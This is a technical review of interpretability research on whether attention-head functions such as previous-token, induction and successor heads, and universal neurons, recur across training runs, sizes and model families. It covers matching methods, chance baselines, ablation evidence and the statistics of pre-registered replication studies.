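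A researcher could estimate the chance level by repeating the whole search with mismatched texts. The researcher would run the anchor head on one prompt and the candidates on another of the same length, then again keep the best match. Agreement due to attention sinks or a general preference for recent tokens would remain, but any agreement that depends on the words would disappear. A real match between two previous-token heads would also remain, which is a drawback, because these heads attend by position regardless of the text. It would be best to report both the matched-text and mismatched-text scores.

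Best matching can also assign the same partner to several heads. Suppose the anchor has heads A and B, the second run has heads C and D, and their similarities are as follows.

| | C | D |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| B | 0.85 | 0.30 |

A and B both match C best, for an average of 0.875, which doesn't reflect that D is left unmatched. If each head can have only one partner, the best arrangement pairs A with D and B with C, for an average of 0.825. The difference is small here, but it would be large if the anchor had two previous-token heads and the other run had only one.

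Searching only the same layer makes the opposite error, because a head that appears one layer later in another model would count as unstable even if it does the same job. Trott found that previous-token heads form at similar times in different runs of the same model, but their positions vary considerably. Searching every layer avoids this error but increases the inflation. In the bell-curve example, the best of all 64 heads in an 8-layer model would average about 0.73.

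### Do unstable heads matter more?

According to the abstract, unstable heads in deeper layers are more important than other heads in the same layer. If so, the heads that a model most depends on in those layers would be the hardest to find again in another training run.

To test this, Bali and colleagues set the output of each head in the anchor to zero and measured how much perplexity rose on the 100 prompts. For each layer, they then calculated the correlation between the heads' stability and this rise. The correlations were small and, in their words, "somewhat noisy", and they tended to be more negative in deeper layers.

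This evidence supports the claim only weakly. A layer with 8 heads gives only 8 points, so a correlation must exceed about 0.71 in absolute value to be significant at the 5 percent level. With 16 heads, the threshold is about 0.50. A trend across several layers could still be real even if no single layer's correlation is significant, but that is a weaker claim than the one in the abstract. Zero ablation can also misjudge a head's importance, for example when backup heads take over its function.

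The version presented at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, has the same abstract, but its summary for lay readers uses more cautious wording that fits the evidence better. It says that unstable heads are relatively more important in "some deeper layers".

### Universal neurons

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) dealt with the inflation directly in a similar study of neurons, *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*. They compared the MLP neurons from five training runs of the same architecture. For every neuron in one run, they calculated how strongly its activation correlated with that of every neuron in each other run over 100 million tokens, and kept the highest correlation from each of those other runs.

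With tens of thousands of candidates, some of those correlations would be high by luck. Gurnee and colleagues therefore repeated the search after replacing the neurons in each layer of the other run with random mixtures of them. The mixtures carry much the same information, but none of them is a unit that the model itself uses. The score is the difference between the two searches:

`excess = average over runs of [ max_j ρ(i, j) − max_j ρ′(i, j) ]`

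where ρ is the correlation with a real neuron and ρ′ the correlation with a mixture. Both terms take a maximum, so both include the inflation, and subtracting one from the other removes much of it. If a neuron's best matches average 0.75 and its best mixtures average 0.30, its excess is 0.45. It would just miss the cutoff of 0.5 that Gurnee and colleagues use for calling a neuron universal, a threshold that they admit has no principled basis.

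Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in GPT-2 medium (about 1.3 percent) passed. The share was 1.26 percent in Pythia 160M and 4.16 percent in GPT-2 small. GPT-2 small has far fewer neurons than GPT-2 medium but more universal ones, roughly 1,500. Gurnee and colleagues found this surprising.

A neuron with a good match in one run usually had one in the others. For universal neurons in GPT-2 medium, the best match scored on average only 0.105 higher in the most similar run than in the least similar run. Matching neurons also tended to sit at similar depths. Many universal neurons had simple descriptions, such as responding to medical text or to words that begin with a certain letter. Some effectively switch an attention head on or off by changing how much it attends to the first token.

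The 0.70 for heads and the 1 percent for neurons measure different things, so they don't show that heads are far more universal than neurons. The 0.70 is an average similarity with no correction for chance, while the 1 percent is the share of neurons that beat a demanding baseline by a wide margin. Applying the same kind of baseline to heads would lower their scores by an amount that depends on how similar unrelated heads are.

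Gurnee and colleagues changed only the random seed because they assumed this was the smallest possible change. If so, models that also differ in data or size should have less in common, so the number of universal neurons across seeds gives a rough upper limit for those models.

*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) followed universal neurons through training. They appeared early and became more numerous, particularly in the deeper layers. In layers 10 and 11, more than 90 percent of the neurons that were universal at one checkpoint were still universal at a later one, while layers 3 to 5 changed more. The study also reports that ablating all the non-universal neurons barely changed the model's predictions, while ablating the universal ones had a larger effect. This result needs independent confirmation, since Gurnee and colleagues classed at least 95 percent of neurons as non-universal. If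 it holds up, the model's predictions depend mostly on the reproducible neurons, which is the reverse of what Bali and colleagues suggest for heads.

### Matching heads by their weights

Newer methods compare the weights themselves, after removing the arbitrary coordinates. Most come from research on merging models, which aims to average the weights of two separately trained networks without ruining them. Averaging two heads that do different jobs would produce a head that does neither, so researchers first have to match heads that do the same job.

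Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, deal with the coordinates in two ways. For the residual stream, they estimate a single rotation that brings the second model's weights as close as possible to the first model's. Within each head, they use the QK and OV circuits, which stay the same however the head's internal coordinates change. The distance between head i in model A and head j in model B is

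`C(i, j) = ‖QK_i(A) − QK_j(B)‖² + ‖OV_i(A) − OV_j(B)‖²`

where each term adds up the squared differences between all the entries of two matrices. They then choose the one-to-one pairing within each layer that has the smallest total distance. Unlike a comparison of attention patterns, this takes into account what a head writes. It also needs no prompts, so it can't overfit to them.

*Update Your Transformer to the Latest Release* (2025) takes a more limited approach, matching the heads first and then reordering the individual units inside each matched pair. Many other changes of coordinates also leave a head's function unchanged, so two equivalent heads could still look different after reordering. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) accounts for this wider range of changes in models with billions of parameters.

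Researchers can test an alignment by blending the weights of the two models. If the models have losses of 3.0 and 3.2, a half-and-half blend should have a loss of about 3.1. A loss of 5.1 would mean a barrier of 2.0 between them. Theus and colleagues report paths with a low or zero barrier between separately trained GPT-2 models, and between separately trained vision transformers, after aligning them, though reordering alone often left a barrier.

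This is encouraging for universality, because a blend of two models is unlikely to work unless most of their parts have counterparts. But it is evidence about whole models, and the blend could predict text well even if some heads had poor counterparts, particularly heads that could be removed with little effect. One of the methods also adjusts the alignment to reduce the blended model's loss, so a low barrier is partly a result of that optimization.

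Pairing heads one to one assumes that each head has a single counterpart in the other model. Theus and colleagues point out that splitting a head in two can leave the model's function unchanged. If both new heads keep the original's QK circuit, and one writes 30 percent of the original's output while the other writes 70 percent, together they do exactly what the original did. One run could therefore have a single head where another has two, with no difference in the computation. A method that allows only one partner per head would report a missing head. Theus and colleagues allow for this by letting heads combine in weighted mixtures.

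*Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) builds on a theorem that if two attention layers give the same output for every possible input, they have the same number of heads, and each head in one can be paired with a head in the other that has the same QK and OV circuits. The theorem assumes that no two heads in a layer share a QK circuit, which rules out split heads, and that the weight matrices have full rank.

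However, the theorem applies only to layers that compute exactly the same function, and real training runs never produce those. Two models could have quite different heads and still make almost identical predictions on ordinary text, because ordinary text is a tiny part of all possible input.

Many current models, including Llama, also need a different comparison because they use rotary position encoding, which rotates queries and keys by an amount that depends on their positions. The attention score then depends on the distance between two tokens as well as on their content, and the plain QK product gives the right score only at distance zero. Two heads with the same product could therefore attend differently to a token ten places back. Tran and colleagues show that rotary encoding greatly limits how a head's queries and keys can be changed without changing its function. For a head whose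 queries have 64 entries, the number of free values in such a change drops from 4,096 to 64. A matching method for these models has to use that smaller set of changes, or it may treat different heads as equivalent.

### Comparing what heads write

Attention patterns don't show what a head writes. If a second run had only negative name movers, matching heads by pattern could pair one with an ordinary name mover from the first run and make the head seem stable, although the two have opposite effects. Matching by pattern can also miss heads that do nearly the same thing. Several tokens often carry the same information, so two heads can attend to different tokens and write nearly the same output.

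A head's output is a vector in its own model's coordinates, so comparing outputs directly between separately trained models would be meaningless. Converting the outputs to logits solves this for models with the same vocabulary, since "Mary" is the same token in both. A researcher could then compare where each head attends and which tokens it promotes and suppresses on the same prompts. This works best for late heads that affect the prediction directly. It would reveal little about a previous-token head, which affects the prediction mainly through other heads.

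Bali and colleagues instead measured how far apart each head's outputs were for every pair of prompts, then placed all the heads on a two-dimensional map according to these distances. Heads from different architectures clustered by relative depth, so a head halfway through a 4-layer model tended to land near heads halfway through an 8-layer one. They take this to mean that a head's role depends more on its relative depth than on the details of the architecture. But heads at the same relative depth read from residual streams at a similar stage of processing, which could make their outputs vary in similar ways even if the heads do different things.

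*Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) compares training runs without pairing their heads. It measures susceptibilities, which describe how each head responds to a slight change in the mix of training data, and uses the values from all the heads to place tokens on a map. Maps from four training runs had very similar overall shapes, with the same kinds of token toward the same ends. The maps also differed, but the researchers studied only the first run closely and don't know what caused the differences. The similar maps suggest that the heads in each run jointly distinguish the same kinds of token, but they don't show that any particular head in one run has a counterpart in another.

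## Whether labelled functions recur across training runs, sizes and model families

Matching heads one by one between two training runs shows how similar the runs are overall. For a functional label to recur, each run only needs to contain a head, anywhere in the model, that performs the labelled function. Previous-token heads could therefore recur in every run even if half of the unlabelled heads had no counterpart. Researchers have to set the criteria for a match before they look for the head in a second model.

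### Five ways for two heads to correspond

Trott proposes five ways that heads in two models can correspond. He takes the idea from neuroscience, where researchers classify cells by what they do, when they are active and what they connect to, even though no two brains match cell for cell.

- Function: both heads pass the same functional test. For example, ablating either one causes the same kind of error.
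- Position: both heads are in the same layer, or the same fraction of the way through their models.
- Time of emergence: both heads form after a similar amount of training.
- Relations: both heads interact with the same kinds of component, as induction heads do with previous-token heads.
- Place in weight space: the weights of both heads fall in the same region or have the same geometry.

Trott says induction heads do well on the first four kinds of correspondence, and he knows of no work that has tested them on the fifth. He treats only function as strictly necessary, and the others as adding confidence that two heads are really alike.

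Emerging at the same point in training is weaker evidence that two heads share a function than having the same relation to other heads. Several kinds of specialised circuit start to form after about 2 to 10 billion tokens of training, so two heads with quite different functions could easily emerge together. Few heads, however, depend on a previous-token head in the way that an induction head does.

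### Previous-token heads in 36 training runs

Trott tested when previous-token heads emerge and where they are in the model, using nine training runs at each of four Pythia sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. At each of 16 checkpoints, he gave each model sentences from ten English stories and recorded the highest previous-token score of any head.

That score rose sharply around step 1,000 of 143,000, after about 2 billion tokens of training. A single curve fitted to all the runs explained 95 percent of the variation. The trajectories of two runs had an average correlation of 0.99 when the models were the same size and 0.95 when they weren't.

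Those correlations need a baseline, because 12 of the 16 checkpoints are at or before step 1,000. Every trajectory is therefore mostly low values followed by a few high ones. If one run's score jumped from 0.1 to 0.9 at the step-1,000 checkpoint and another's made the same jump one checkpoint later, their trajectories would still have a correlation of 0.86. The measured correlations are well above that, so the agreement in timing is probably real, but its precision is hard to judge from so few late checkpoints.

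The heads' positions varied much more. In the 14-million-parameter model, the strongest previous-token heads formed in layer 3 in some runs and layer 4 in others. Across sizes, there was only some evidence of a peak in the middle layers. Trott concludes that the timing of these heads' appearance is systematic but their location is not.

Larger models had earlier, steeper rises and higher peaks. Some of the difference in peaks may come from the number of heads, since each peak is the best of 24 heads in the smallest model and the best of 384 in the largest. It would be fairer to compare the smallest model's best head with the best of 24 heads drawn at random from the largest.

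Trott measured only where heads attend, so the study shows that an attention pattern recurs, and leaves the functional correspondence untested.

### Disambiguation heads that may be previous-token heads

Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, looked for heads with a more specialised function: attending from an ambiguous noun to the word that settles its meaning. For example, "lamb" means food in "marinated lamb" and an animal in "friendly lamb". To measure how well a model separates the meanings, they compared the distances between its vectors for the noun with people's ratings of how related the two uses are.

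They repeated this analysis on all nine runs of Pythia-14M, using all 154 checkpoints. In every run, performance changed sharply at similar points in training, and the largest changes in attention came between steps 1,000 and 2,000. The head that attended most to the disambiguating word was in layer 3 in about half the runs and layer 4 in the others.

In these sentences, however, the disambiguating word always comes immediately before the noun, so a previous-token head would score highly even if it did not track meaning. Rivière and Trott tested for this in the main release of the model by inserting a few words between the two, as in "friendly sort of lamb". Head 3.2, which had scored highest, now attended mainly to "of", while head 3.1 still attended to "friendly". When the disambiguating word was a verb or another noun, almost entirely different heads attended to it.

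Rivière and Trott conclude that the heads in this small model may take part in disambiguating nouns but aren't general disambiguation heads. Heads 3.1 and 3.2 do have a causal role. Zeroing their query and key matrices, which makes a head spread its attention evenly, hurt performance more than zeroing those of two other heads in layer 3.

They didn't repeat the inserted words or the ablations on the other seeds. In the same nine runs, Trott had found that the strongest previous-token heads were also in layers 3 and 4. The two studies may therefore have found many of the same heads, in which case the second adds little evidence that a disambiguation function recurs. Running the "sort of" sentences through all nine models would be an easy way to check.

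The 410-million-parameter model had several heads that kept attending to the disambiguating word when its position or part of speech changed. But ablating heads reduced performance about 30 times less than in the small model, and ablating the six most robust heads had no clear effect on the best-performing layer. The label therefore describes the attention of these heads better than it does in the small model, but the evidence that the model depends on them is weaker. Ablation may have had less effect because the model's many heads overlap in function.

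### The same algorithm with different heads

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues provide evidence about function and relations in their 2024 paper, *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*. They studied four simple tasks, including the one with sentences about John and Mary, in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. At each checkpoint, they searched for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80 percent of the model's performance, then scored its heads for known functions.

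Induction heads emerged soon after 2 billion tokens of training in most models, and name movers emerged between 2 and 8 billion. Each type emerged at similar points across model sizes. The models' performance on the tasks rose at about the same time or shortly afterwards. Larger models didn't always learn faster. On the John and Mary task, the models with 6.9 and 12 billion parameters learned about as slowly as the one with 160 million.

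The heads that perform a function can change during a single training run. In Pythia-160M, head 4.6 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped being one at about 30 billion. Head 5.9, the main successor head, lost that function late in training, just as head 11.0 gained it. The model's performance stayed stable throughout. Rivière and Trott saw something similar and call it "passing the baton". A head's label can therefore be wrong for a later checkpoint of the same model.

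Tigges and colleagues then tested whether the algorithm changed when the heads did. They split the John and Mary circuit into three steps. First, the induction and duplicate-token heads feed the S-inhibition heads. The S-inhibition heads then steer the name movers. Finally, the name movers and copy suppression heads change the logits.

For each step, they used path patching to measure

`importance = effect of ablating the labelled heads / effect of ablating every component that could act at that step`

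If ablating the S-inhibition heads' route to the name movers lowered the logit difference by 1.2, and ablating all the earlier heads' routes lowered it by 2.0, the importance would be 60 percent. Measured values were generally above 50 percent, and above 70 percent for the heads that change the logits. They stayed stable while individual heads took on and lost their functions, and were also high in the larger models. This is good evidence that the relations between labelled heads recur across sizes, although up to half of the effect at some steps may come from components without those labels.

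Pythia-160M, however, had no duplicate-token heads in its circuit, while the larger models did. Copy suppression heads lower the logit of the correct name in GPT-2 small, but in Pythia they mostly lower the logit of the wrong name, which helps. Tigges and colleagues explain that the model already strongly predicts both names when these heads act, and the heads suppress whichever name the text repeats most. The heads perform the same operation in both model families, but their effect in Pythia can't be inferred from their effect in GPT-2.

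The criteria for a label were fairly lenient. A head had to score above 10 percent on the relevant functional test, and ablating it had to lower the logit difference. The John and Mary dataset had only 70 sentences. Tigges and colleagues followed one training run at each size, so their results don't show how much the circuits vary with the seed. They warn that harder tasks, which allow more possible algorithms, may not show the same consistency.

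### Successor heads in three model families

Successor heads are a stronger case for recurrence than heads found only in the Pythia models, which share their training data and much of their design. Gould and colleagues found successor heads in Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama-2 models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters.

They identified these heads from the weights. For each token in eight ordered sequences, such as days, months, letters and the numbers from 1 to 200, they passed the token's starting vector through the first MLP and then through a head's OV circuit. A head succeeds on "Monday" if it raises "Tuesday" more than any other day. A head counts as a successor head if it succeeds on more than half of the tokens.

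A head with random preferences would succeed on only about 3 percent, so the threshold is well above chance. But numbers make up about two-thirds of the listed tokens, and a head that increments only numbers might still pass. Gould and colleagues therefore also report the best head's score on each sequence separately for three of the models.

"Successor Heads" closely examines the strongest successor head in Pythia-1.4B and finds that its input encodes position in the same way across different sequences. The vectors for "2", "32" and "February" all contain the same feature, which roughly means "ends in 2". Subtracting the feature for 5 from the vector for "fifth" and adding the feature for 7 made the head promote "eighth", as it would for "seventh".

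When the new digit was larger than the old one, such edits worked in 89 percent of cases for the numbers 20 to 29 and 53 percent for months. They worked much less well when it was smaller, and they failed for days and letters. Gould and colleagues report that the other models have similar features, not just similar outputs, but they claim only the weak form of universality.

A successor head's full behavior is less clearly universal. On passages from the Pile, Pythia's training data, incrementing accounted for about 38 percent of the loss reduction from Pythia-1.4B's successor head. The head also completed acronyms, copied earlier tokens and promoted later items in a sequence. The study doesn't establish whether the successor heads in GPT-2 and Llama-2 also complete acronyms. "Successor head" may therefore name an operation that recurs across models in heads whose other functions vary.

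Like the word-relation scores from Elhelo and Geva, these results can't separate differences between families from differences between seeds.

### A retrieval circuit in six training runs

In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, a preprint from May 2026, Xu tries to identify circuits that differ from seed to seed. Xu trained a 51-million-parameter model six times on simple children's stories, one in ten of which contained a "secret code" that the model had to recall when asked for it later. The task resembles induction but isn't the standard induction test. Xu is the sole author and leaves parts of the argument to two companion papers still in preparation.

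The method looks for heads whose output varies with the content of the text. Xu collects a head's output vectors at the question for 2,000 examples and computes

`PR = exp(−Σ_i p_i log p_i)`

where p_i is the share of the output's total squared size that lies along direction i. If every output points the same way, PR is 1. If the outputs are spread evenly over four directions, it is 4. In the run with seed 42, four heads in layer 0 went from about 2 to more than 20 as the model learned the task. At the question, they attended to the code 42 to 95 times as much as to an average other position.

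Removing these four heads late in training cut accuracy from 84 to 15 percent, while removing four others from the same layer had no effect. In this run, the attention patterns and the ablation results agree well.

In the other five runs, the method selected heads only in layers 5 to 7. Xu concludes that all six models solve the task with different heads and states in a figure caption that ablating one seed's circuit in another seed's model has no effect, but the detailed results for seed 271 contradict this.

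| Heads removed from the seed 271 model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 52.6% |
| The four selected for seed 271, in layers 6 and 7 | 27.3% |
| The four selected for seed 42, in layer 0 | 25.1% |
| Random heads from layers 6 and 7 | 51.8% |

The heads from seed 42 mattered at least as much to this model as its own selected heads did. Elsewhere in the preprint, Xu accepts this result and calls the heads common to both seeds. But head numbers within a layer are arbitrary, and there are 1,820 ways to choose four heads from 16, so the same four slots are very unlikely to end up with the same function by chance. Perhaps removing any four heads from layer 0 would damage this model, but the table has no random control from that layer.

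Seed 42 is also the only run whose selected heads are all in layer 0. Xu lists an optimizer setting for this run but doesn't make clear whether the other five runs used it. Since Bali and colleagues found that the optimizer affects how stable heads are, the difference may not come from the seed alone. The six runs suggest that the layer of a retrieval circuit can vary a lot, but they're weak evidence for six separate circuits.

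### Induction heads in three model designs

Xu also looked for induction heads in Pythia 1B and two models from the Allen Institute for AI, OLMo 1B and OLMoE. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its MLP weights for each token. The test used 2,000 sequences of random tokens. In each sequence, one token appeared twice, and the model had to predict the token that had followed it the first time. The table converts Xu's percentages into counts.

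| Model | Induction heads removed | Correct, intact | Correct, heads removed | Correct, random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 3 | 81 | 5 | 88 |
| OLMo 1B | 3 | 20 | 1 | 44 |
| OLMoE | 4 | 96 | 0 | 26 |

All three models have heads with the induction pattern, and removing them eliminates nearly all the correct answers. But the intact models answer correctly at most 5 percent of the time, so the evidence that these heads are necessary for induction comes from very few correct answers. In OLMo, removing random heads more than doubled the number of correct answers. A better test would repeat a long random sequence, which would give the model many more matching tokens.

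Xu's results on ordinary text are more useful. In OLMoE, removing the four induction heads lowered accuracy on predictable repeated tokens about 7.5 times as much as removing random heads from the same layers. On the random sequences, removing eight or nine previous-token heads nearly eliminated correct answers in all three models. This fits the two-head mechanism that Elhage and colleagues described, though the baselines are just as low.

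Xu's further claim that 17 to 19 percent of heads do identifiable specialised work regardless of model size depends heavily on how Xu counted. Xu took the 30 highest-ranked of 144 heads in two models and the 80 highest-ranked of 384 in a third. Both selections are 20.8 percent of the total, so the share could not exceed that, and it fell between 17 and 19 percent because most of the selected heads received a label. A different count gave about 18 percent in two Pythia models, but between 5 and 27 percent in the three larger ones.

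### Small networks that learn group operations

Chughtai and colleagues argue that networks trained on group operations work by multiplying matrices from the groups' irreducible representations. Mathematicians have catalogued these representations, so the networks are a stricter test of universality than language models.

Even so, the seed affected which of these a network learned and in what order, so the task and architecture alone did not determine the implementation. Because the order varied, not every trained network can be expected to show the regular timing found in Pythia.

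*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) gives a rival explanation of similar networks, based on cosets instead of matrix multiplication. A subgroup is a smaller group inside a group, and its cosets divide the whole group into equal-sized, non-overlapping parts. For example, of the 120 ways to rearrange five objects, the 24 that leave object 5 in place form a subgroup. Its cosets are five sets of 24, one for each position where object 5 can end up.

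Following objects through these sets can solve the task without explicitly multiplying matrices. If the first rearrangement moves object 5 to position 2, and the second moves whatever is in position 2 to position 4, the combined result puts object 5 in position 4. That leaves 24 of the 120 possible answers. Following a second object leaves 6, a third leaves 2, and a fourth leaves only the right one.

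The two explanations are hard to tell apart because they use closely related information. A table showing where each of five objects goes is a 5-by-5 matrix of zeros and ones. Removing its constant part leaves one of the irreducible representations in Chughtai and colleagues' account. A network that follows objects through cosets would therefore have weights that line up with that representation, just as a network that multiplies matrices would. Weights that fit a representation thus show which information the network uses, but not which algorithm it runs.

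A researcher could separate the two by replacing one input with another from the same coset and recording each neuron's response. A neuron that tracks only the coset should respond the same way, while one that encodes a general matrix entry should often respond differently. The test would have to cover several subgroups and seeds, since different networks, or different neurons in one network, could use different methods.

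Both 2023 papers support the idea that training favours a limited family of solutions, so their dispute is mainly about which algorithm those solutions use. Labels for attention heads raise the same issue, because a researcher counting how often a mechanism recurs needs the right description of it. For example, "uses this representation" could be true of every network in the family even if "multiplies these matrices" is false of some.

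### Why a function might recur

If the same function appears in many models, the models may have learned it from the same data, their architecture may make it easy to learn, or it may be so useful for predicting text that almost any successfully trained model learns it. These explanations overlap, because how useful a function is depends on the training data. A successor head, for instance, would rarely help predict text in a corpus without dates, numbered lists or other sequences.

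Trott expects previous-token and induction heads to be more general than functions defined by abstract human concepts, because they are useful for working directly with the sequences of tokens that a language model has to predict. The disambiguation heads fit that expectation, since attention to the previous token can explain the pattern that recurs across seeds.

Tigges and colleagues emphasise the role of the training data. According to one theory of how models improve with scale, models learn skills in order of how often the skills are needed. This would explain why Pythia models of different sizes acquire the same functions at similar times, since they all train on the same dataset. But they also use the same batch size, about 2.1 million tokens per step, so two billion tokens always means about 1,000 updates to the weights. We therefore can't tell from the results whether the text or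 the number of updates sets the timing.

Architecture affects how a model implements a function. When Olsson and colleagues built the previous token into each key, induction no longer needed a previous-token head. The usefulness of induction can explain why models with and without this change both learn it, but not why they implement it differently.

The group networks also show that usefulness doesn't determine which solution a network learns when several work equally well. The result can then depend on the random seed. For attention heads, this would mean that an operation recurs reliably while its layer, the number of heads that perform it and those heads' other functions vary.

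Separating these causes requires training runs that change one thing at a time.

| What changes | What stays the same | What the comparison tests |
|---|---|---|
| The corpus, such as stories, computer code or another language | Architecture, optimizer and number of tokens | Whether the function depends on a particular kind of text |
| The architecture | The text, its order and the optimizer | Whether the function depends on a particular design |
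| How often sequences repeat within a text | Architecture, vocabulary and word frequencies | Whether induction heads form later, or never, when induction is less useful |
| The batch size | Architecture and the text | Whether a head forms after a certain amount of text or a certain number of updates |

Each comparison needs several seeds, or an ordinary difference between runs could look like an effect of the corpus or the architecture.

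Existing models provide only parts of this design. OLMo 1B and OLMoE, which draw on the same data source but differ in architecture, both have induction heads. So does Pythia 1B, which differs from them in both data and architecture. Successor heads recur across three families with different corpora, but those corpora contain a lot of similar English text. Their recurrence therefore doesn't show what would happen if ordered sequences were rare.

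Xu describes a model whose training data changed late in training from one collection of English web text to another. The same five induction heads passed the threshold before and after the change. This shows that heads can persist through a modest change of data once they have formed, but not that a model trained from scratch on the second collection would have formed them.

The repetition experiment would be the most informative for induction heads. A researcher could train small models on text in which 0, 1, 5 or 20 percent of passages contain a repeated sequence, with several seeds at each level. If induction heads recur because they are useful, they should appear in nearly every run above some level of repetition and form earlier as repetition becomes more common. If they also appeared in the models trained without repetition, the architecture or the training method would be a better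 explanation.

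## Telling a universal function from an overfitted label

A label can be accurate without naming a universal function. It may describe a head that retrained copies of the model lack.

The opposite error is easier to miss, because a flawed score can give the same wrong label in every run. On phrases such as "friendly lamb", Rivière and Trott found apparent disambiguation heads in all nine runs of Pythia-14M, but a head that simply attends to the previous token would also have scored well.

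### Four explanations for a good score

The table gives four possible explanations for why a head fits its label on the prompts that suggested the label, and the results a researcher should expect under each.

| Explanation | Fresh text | Null models | Ablation | New seeds | New architectures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurring function | Label holds | Score much lower | Harms the behavior the label names | Most runs have a head that passes | Often passes, perhaps with a different mechanism |
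| Real function of one run | Label holds | Score much lower | Harms the behavior the label names | Few runs have such a head | Few models have such a head |
| Label true only of its prompts | Holds on similar prompts, fails on other text | Score lower on the original prompts | Harms the original task, but not everything the label implies | May pass every time on the original prompts | May pass on the original prompts |
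| Product of search | Usually falls to chance | The same search finds equally good labels | No worse than removing random heads | Passes only at the chance rate | Passes only at the chance rate |

A head's function may recur across training runs, or it may be real but specific to one run. Both kinds pass every test inside the original model, so only new training runs can clearly distinguish them. Finding the same function in another architecture is also evidence that it recurs, but not finding it is harder to interpret, because the function may depend on the architecture.

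Retraining a model with new seeds does little to distinguish a function that recurs across runs from a label that is true only on the prompts it was based on. Distinguishing them requires text on which the label and its rival predict different things, such as "friendly sort of lamb". The same text also distinguishes such a label from a real function that appears in only one run.

Null models are the best way to separate a product of search from the other three. Fresh text is less reliable, because a label that matches a fixed quirk of a head by luck can still fit on new text. New prompts from the original template can also help, since a prompt-bound label should still fit on them and most lucky matches should not. New seeds separate a product of search from a recurring function if the label and threshold stay fixed. They do not separate it from a real function of one run, because both should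 fail on new seeds.

A label may also fail on new seeds because a single head was the wrong unit of analysis. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, recommend treating the choice of unit as a hypothesis, since an algorithm can stay stable while the components that carry it out change. Before concluding that a run lacks a function, a researcher should check whether several heads perform it together.

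### Designing a decisive study

A researcher can explore the first model freely. Before training any new models, they should publish a dated plan that states the label as a rule about where the head attends and what it writes, along with the score, the threshold, the test text and the behavior that ablating the head should harm. *Learned, Then Lost* (2026), a study of what models retain from a single training example, shows that this is practical. It covers 32 training runs, with eight seeds under each of four conditions, and none of the runs for the registered comparisons existed when the plan was fixed.

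The threshold needs care because heads near it can pass or fail by luck. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens with claims that a small set of heads carries a model's answer. The usual practice is to test many candidate sets on a batch of prompts and see whether any passes. When a claim was false by half a percentage point, this practice accepted it 38 percent of the time with 100 prompts and 16 percent of the time with 2,000.

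Their alternative keeps testing until the evidence is strong enough to keep false claims below 5 percent, and it counts only tests made after someone has proposed the set. It accepted none of these false claims in 3,600 trials. Halving the gap between a set's true score and the threshold roughly quadruples the number of tests needed. A study of labels could instead set two thresholds, counting a run as a success if it scores above 0.5, a failure if it scores below 0.3, and undecided in between. Counting undecided runs as failures would give a cautious estimate of how often the function occurs.

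Whoever scores the heads, whether a person or a language model, should not know which networks are trained and which are null models. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) prints a response in which GPT-5 lists heads 9.6 and 9.9 of GPT-2 small as name movers and 10.7 as a negative name mover, so GPT-5's labels for GPT-2 small could come from published papers. New training runs have no published labels. For an existing model, a colleague can hide the known head numbers by shuffling the heads within each layer.

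Each trained run should also be compared with its own null models, such as an early checkpoint and 20 random networks, searched the same way as the run itself. The Monte Carlo test then limits how often a run without the function passes.

The causal test should compare the labelled heads with several random sets, because a single set can give a badly misleading estimate of what removing ordinary heads does. In Pythia 1B, Xu found that removing one random set raised accuracy on an induction test from 4 to 36 percent. When eight other random sets were removed, one set at a time, accuracy ranged from under 1 to 28 percent and averaged 8 percent.

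Even a clean ablation result may not support the label. In *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, Quirke (2026) ablated five heads in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875 nats on clock-time problems and by at most 0.486 on other tasks. Restoring the leading head's normal output over the prompt repaired 82 percent of the damage. These results may not be enough to show that this head signals whether to add or subtract.

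Quirke tested this by moving the head's output from an addition prompt into a matched subtraction prompt. The log-probability of the addition answer rose by 1.209, but it rose by 1.338 in a control where both prompts asked for the same operation, so the head evidently carried something about the prompt in general. Quirke ran the full set of controls in only about 8 of 15 model-task combinations, and the method might miss some kinds of stored operation. Still, a registered study should include a prediction this specific, because ablation alone would not have exposed the wrong label.

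Finally, the report should list every run, including those where the search found nothing. *A Circuit, Not The Circuit* (2026), a registered study of the non-transformer language model Mamba-2, is a good example. It marks the controls added during revision as unplanned and repeats 102 of its measurements on a second dataset. One pattern involving line breaks did not replicate there, so the paper reclassifies it as specific to the first dataset.

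### How many training runs?

Suppose a function appears in a share f of all runs that a training recipe could produce. If the runs are independent and the test makes no errors, the chance that all n runs have the function is fⁿ. The one-sided 95 percent lower bound is the value of f at which that chance is 5 percent:

`lower bound = 0.05^(1/n)`

Five successes out of five give a lower bound of 0.55, so the function could still be missing from almost half of all runs. Nine out of nine give 0.72 and fifty out of fifty give 0.94. To get above 0.90, a study needs 29 runs without a failure.

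Detection errors weaken these figures. If the test finds the function in a share s of the runs that have it, and wrongly finds it in a share a of those that don't, the share of runs that pass is

`q = f · s + (1 − f) · a`

Solving for f gives f = (q − a) / (s − a). When every run passes, setting s to 1 is the cautious choice because it gives the smallest f. The table uses s = 1 and the lower bound on q.

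| Runs | All pass, no errors | One run fails, no errors | All pass, a = 0.2 | All pass, a = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.55 | 0.34 | 0.44 | 0.10 |
| 9 | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.43 |
| 50 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.88 |

Searching many heads can easily produce a false-positive rate of 0.5 or more. If a head without the function passes 1 percent of the time, and the 144 heads in a copy of GPT-2 small pass or fail independently, at least one will pass in 76 percent of runs. Nine successes in nine runs would then give no lower bound above zero on the share of runs that have the function, because that result would occur 9 percent of the time even if none had it. The threshold therefore has to control the error rate for the whole search in each run.

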